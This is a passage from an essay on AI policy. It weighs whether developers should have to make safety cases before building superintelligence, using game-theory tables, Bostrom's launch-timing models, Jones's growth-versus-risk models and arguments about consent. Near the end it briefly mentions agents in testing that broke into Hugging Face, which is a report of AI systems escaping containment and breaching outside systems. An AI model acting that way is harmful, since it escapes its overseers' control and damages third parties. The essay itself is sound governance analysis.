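The policy nevertheless recommends something close to the strong duty for the whole industry. Third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. So Anthropic's argument from competition is an objection to one developer accepting the duty alone, but it also supports imposing the duty on every developer.

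### Waiting if the others wait

Game theorists call one version of this problem an assurance game. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each wait for a convincing safety case or build now. In each cell, the first number shows how good the result is for A and the second how good it is for B.

| | B waits | B builds now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A builds now | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both wait, because they then get a safer system and neither falls behind. But if B builds now, A would rather build too, since it would face the danger from B's system either way. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 4*p* to A and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so waiting is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

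Getting every company to wait is harder when there are more rivals. Suppose A has four competitors, is 90% sure that each will wait, and gets the worst result if even one of them builds. The chance that all four wait is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%, so A builds. All the companies could end up building even if each wants to wait and trusts each of the others fairly well.

If building alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by building no matter what the other does. A company might see its position this way if it expected enormous profits and thought the danger small. Assurances would not be enough to stop it, but a law could. If the law took two points from anyone who built without an accepted safety case, doing so would never be better than waiting in either version of the game.

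OpenAI describes its position as an assurance game, though it doesn't use the term. In its statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI complains that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that shared standards would stop caution from being a disadvantage. It adds that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future. A company can easily claim to prefer waiting together to winning alone, so the pause, which hurt OpenAI competitively, is better evidence of this preference than the statement.

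OpenAI published its perplexity figures partly to help create a shared measure of progress. But outsiders can't yet check the figures, so companies can't use them to reassure one another. Anthropic suggests that, until governments act, standards organizations and auditors could review safety arguments under voluntary agreements. This would help most if the reviewers told every participant whether the others had passed, because confidential results wouldn't reassure competitors.

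Semafor reports that in early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down on its own without regulation. But OpenAI paused later that year, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run. Companies can evidently delay for a few weeks despite competition, which is enough time to write the fairly short safety case a developer could offer before pretraining.

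### Competition with China

Shared standards among American companies would not bind their Chinese rivals. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. But Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills that would tighten controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz believes the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, and wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

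The AI plans that the United States and China published in July 2025 offered little assurance, since neither included a promise to hold back a dangerous system if the other country did the same. The White House titled its plan *Winning the Race*. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, although China had long aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

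Bostrom suggests that in a close race, the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors might check that the biggest AI data centres were idle. This would be easier than getting each country to accept the other's safety cases, because an inspector can see whether a data centre is running without learning any trade secrets.

Foreign competition limits how long one country can sensibly make its developers wait. If they are six months ahead, a three-month review uses up half their lead. If they are level, refusing permission could let a foreign system arrive first. But a government that feared this could still require a safety case, and approve the project despite a weak one if it judged that the foreign system would be even more dangerous. It would then be accountable for that decision, and would know more about the risk it was accepting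 than if it had never asked for a safety case.

### Superintelligence as a risky operation

A developer that argues that delay would keep medicines from patients has to assume that its rivals won't build the system soon. If a rival is about to build it, patients will get the medicines from the rival, and one developer's caution does them little harm. Caution holds up the medicines only if no rival is close behind, and in that case waiting also postpones the danger. The arguments from competition and delay can each be partly right, but they can't both apply at full strength.

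Bostrom makes the most developed case for speed. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. The operation may kill her immediately, but she will not live long without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. Refusing to build it is unlike refusing to play Russian roulette, a comparison others have made, because people would still die of something.

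In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%. Bostrom does not claim that a 97% risk would be acceptable, and the figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI extended the average remaining life from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

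People can also launch later, after more safety research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how long they should wait to maximize the life expectancy of people now alive. The rates in the first column are relative, so a 10% yearly reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18% in the first year.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | If the risk starts at 5% | If it starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% |
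|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |

In the model, launching immediately is best when safety research is slow, because people would die during a delay that did little to reduce the risk. A long wait is best when the risk is high and research reduces it steadily.

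Many of these waits are probably too short, even if only people now alive count. To give people an average of 40 more years, the model assigns everyone a one in 40 chance of dying each year. In a world of eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. The real number is lower because many people are young and will probably die decades from now. This matters because the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to

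(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*k* + *m*<sub>0</sub>)

where *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after the launch and *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105, and Bostrom's death rate gives a launch at a risk of about 19%. The real death rate, about 0.75% a year, gives a launch at about 6%. Starting from a risk of 20%, people would then wait about 11 years instead of eight months, or somewhat less because the death rate among those now alive would rise as they aged.

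### What does a year's delay cost?

A simpler calculation compares deaths directly. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the eight billion alive. Suppose AI would either kill everyone, with probability *p*, or put an end to all these deaths. If developers wait a year, 60 million people die, and the survivors then face a lower risk, *p*′. Counting only people now living, the delay saves lives on average if

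*p* − *p*′ > 0.0075 × (1 − *p*′)

So a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. The exact figure is slightly lower, because the people who die during the delay would have faced the risk from AI too. For example, a risk of 10% would have to fall below about 9.3%. If the risk is 0.5%, a year's delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely.

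The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI would end all deaths, and the delay lasts a year | 0.75 |
| The delay lasts three months | 0.19 |
| AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths | 0.075 |
| AI would give those who would have died 15 more years, while extinction would cost people 40 years on average | 0.28 |
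| Other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which AI would remove | 0.85 |
| Another 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future, and they count equally | 0.0000006 |

The first row assumes a large benefit from AI. Bostrom himself doubts that systems slightly weaker than superintelligence would quickly lower the death rate, since new treatments need long trials and then worldwide distribution. An ordinary frontier model would prevent far fewer deaths than that row assumes, so delaying one would do much less harm.

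Some developers' own forecasts easily justify a delay of this length. Amodei has put the chance that things go very badly at 25%, and thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Even if the chance of extinction were only 10%, halving it with two years of research would cut it by five percentage points, well above the 1.5 or so needed to justify the delay. If the chance were 1%, even eliminating it would not be enough. The cost of delay is therefore a weak objection for a developer that has publicly described AI as dangerous. It is a serious one for a developer that thinks AI is fairly safe, but somebody has to examine the evidence to find out which developer is right.

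### How much risk is growth worth?

AI could also make people much richer. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) uses an economic model to examine how much danger that would justify. In a simple version of the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner can switch it off at any time, which ends both the growth and the danger. At the start, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

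Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk to life. The planner should therefore stop once a year of life is worth 10% / 1% = 10 times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly additional wealth comes to matter less to people.

| *γ* | How long the planner runs AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% |
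| 2 | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2% |

When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, and Jones finds that the planner would accept a one in three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, even limitless wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, so the planner has much less to gain from taking the risk. But if AI also halved the death rate, even a planner with a *γ* of 3 would accept a risk of around 25%, because people who might otherwise die of cancer have reason to care about their total chance of death from any cause.

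The one in three result is also sensitive to the assumed yearly risk. If that risk were 2% instead of 1%, the planner should stop once a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six, so the planner would never switch AI on, even with a *γ* of 1. Anyone using the model to defend building a system therefore needs a fairly accurate estimate of the system's risk, and producing that estimate is a large part of making a safety case.

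A later paper by the same economist, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), starts from evidence that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% chance of death. In most of its scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States that is roughly $300 billion a year, far more than any safety case is likely to cost.

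### Who agreed to the operation?

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult just because the operation would raise her life expectancy. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian planner schedule the surgery. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent", and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

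People who will die this year have not consented to waiting either, so supporters of speed have a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks delay is harmless. But the needs of dying people do not normally justify endangering everyone else, just as a patient's claim to treatment does not extend to an operation that could kill everyone else in the hospital.

How much delay is worthwhile also depends on the person. For a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying this year is about 0.07%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by about 0.07 percentage points. A cancer patient with an even chance of surviving the year should almost never want to wait. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have less time. That argument deserves weight, but it would be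 more convincing if the old and the sick had asked to take the risk.

Häggström doubts that many people would ask for it. He expects that an ordinary person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence for this. But people do care about things that life expectancy leaves out, such as whether their grandchildren will have a world to live in.

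Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his calculation and says they would need a separate analysis. His 2003 paper showed that if future people count, lowering the risk of extinction could justify very long delays. Häggström thinks that leaving them out lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions while denying that he recommends them. The accusation is a little unfair, since Bostrom puts the restriction in his title and warns that his analysis does not support any particular policy. But the analysis gives no reason to ignore everyone not yet born, and a government that relied on it would need one.

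The surgery analogy supports a duty to explain. Before a patient agrees to an operation, the surgeon has to tell her how likely it is to kill her and what the alternatives are. Doctors can skip this in an emergency if the patient is unconscious, but that exception doesn't apply to AI development because people can be asked about it. A developer that accepts the analogy should therefore accept at least the weak duty and make its justification public.

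### How long would the wait be?

A safety case delays a system only by the time it adds to the project. If it takes three months to write, and engineers are still preparing the training run for two of those months, the delay is one month. Even if AI would end all deaths, about five million people would die during that month, and cutting the chance of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points would save as many lives in expectation.

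Bostrom's more detailed models also favour some delay. He expects safety research to speed up once a highly capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. For many initial levels of risk, the best plan in these models is to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

He also considers the case where researchers don't know how dangerous the system is but can run tests as they make it safer. The best policy is to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the wait slightly without changing the risk. A safety case similarly makes the decision depend on evidence instead of a fixed date. His argument therefore delays the duty more than it weakens it, by moving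 the main check from before training to before wide use.

That timing works only if the system is safe to study. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a developer would have to justify the system's containment before testing begins.

Bostrom has a more direct objection to the strong duty. He thinks rules that permit superintelligence only once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that officials would struggle to write sensible criteria. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists many ways a pause could backfire. Companies might produce paperwork that does nothing to reduce the danger, work might move to military projects or less scrupulous countries, and a temporary pause might become permanent. He finds it more attractive for a leading company to pause and use up its own lead working on safety, because that kind of pause ends when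 a competitor catches up, although it would end then even if the system was still dangerous.

The strong duty is hardest to defend if nobody can make a convincing safety case and research makes no progress. Suppose the risk stays at 10%, which is 800 million expected deaths, and AI would otherwise end all deaths. After a little over 13 years of waiting, 800 million people would have died of ordinary causes. If only people now alive mattered, and they all accepted the gamble, making them wait much longer would be hard to justify. But a developer could not know it was in this situation without first trying to make a safety case, and it would have to show the people at risk why the attempt had failed before asking them to accept the gamble.
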